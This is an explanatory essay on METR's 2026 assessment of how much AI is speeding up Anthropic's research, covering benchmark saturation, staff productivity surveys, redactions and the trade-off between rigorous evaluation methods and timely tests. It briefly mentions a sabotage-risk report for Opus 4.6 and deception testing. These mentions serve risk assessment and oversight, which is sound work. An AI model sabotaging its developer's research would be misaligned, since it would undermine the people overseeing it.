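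METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. Later evidence led it to accept that the risk was very low, including its own test results and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Its updated review also drew on early MirrorCode results. Applied tests from outside Anthropic therefore helped to settle a question that Anthropic's own tests no longer could. METR's time horizon for the model was still some help, though imprecise.

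As a further precaution, Anthropic prepared a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as its policy promised for models above the research threshold. This made the outcome depend less on the survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought the release was right but described Anthropic's process as "breaking down" and doubted that it would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

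By August, Anthropic had become less confident in its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). It believed the research was going significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed.

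### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR carried out that review as part of a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) had proposed this kind of work, with regular assessments of whole companies based on real-world evidence, capability tests, extrapolation and information from the companies themselves. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

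The assessment began with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an earlier estimate of 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR included Anthropic's most recent unreleased models.

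The result also depended on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

An index can't show why progress sped up, so METR combined it with internal data, including training compute, staff numbers, the efficiency of training methods and the amount of code written. Anthropic's training compute had not been growing any faster than before, so METR could confidently rule out faster compute growth as the explanation.

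METR also held about 15 interviews and looked at staff surveys and informal polls. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

These answers are hard to reconcile with an index that rose only about twice as fast. People may overestimate the benefit, or they may finish their own tasks much sooner but then wait for experiments that need scarce computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted even a fourfold gain from an earlier model. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI.

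METR combined the evidence by judgment, without a formula. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Members of the team disagreed, and their view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as they received more data.

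The benchmark part of the assessment has the same weaknesses as the tests behind it. METR warned that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers (according to a German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. If progress continues, the next assessment will need new tests or have to rely more on interviews and internal data.

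#### Can anyone repeat it?

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR.

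That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the secrecy limits what other evaluators can learn from the assessment. They can copy its general plan of comparing growth rates, looking for causes in company data and disclosing which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, but they can't check how METR weighed the hidden measurements or whether another team would have reached the same conclusions. Until a second team can make those checks, the assessment is strong applied work, but its method is only partly tested.

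Outsiders must therefore trust METR's judgement and independence. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

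### Better methods or timely tests?

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, made an early case for better methods in *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024), arguing that companies and governments were starting to base important decisions on tests that lacked the rigour of older safety fields. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models, and many did not clearly define the ability they claimed to measure. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, warned that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

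The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has funded both applied and foundational work. It tests advanced models before companies release them, and in 2025 its researchers published HiBayES, a statistical framework for estimating uncertainty when an evaluation has few runs or related groups of tasks. Such a framework can remain useful after any particular set of tasks is outdated.

The argument for putting timely coverage first is that people have to make decisions before better methods are ready. Burnham's preference for small, quickly built tests fits this view. Trials that measure how much AI helps people can take months, and by then the developer may have released a newer model. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Anthropic finished training at least one new model in that time.

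The Opus 4.6 case gives each side some support. Anthropic most needed harder tasks, and better statistics would not have made the saturated ones informative again. But when it turned to a survey, the survey's weaknesses were mostly in its method. A larger sample, finer answer options and more neutral questions would have cost far less than a new set of month-long tasks.

Funders can make some foundational work a condition of an applied grant. A funder paying for new tasks could ask the builders to keep some items secret so that later versions of the test can be linked to this one, save every model's answer to every item, and record which faults reviewers find. These records would cost little to collect while the test is running, but would be much harder to recover after the owner has retired the test and companies have withdrawn the models that took it.
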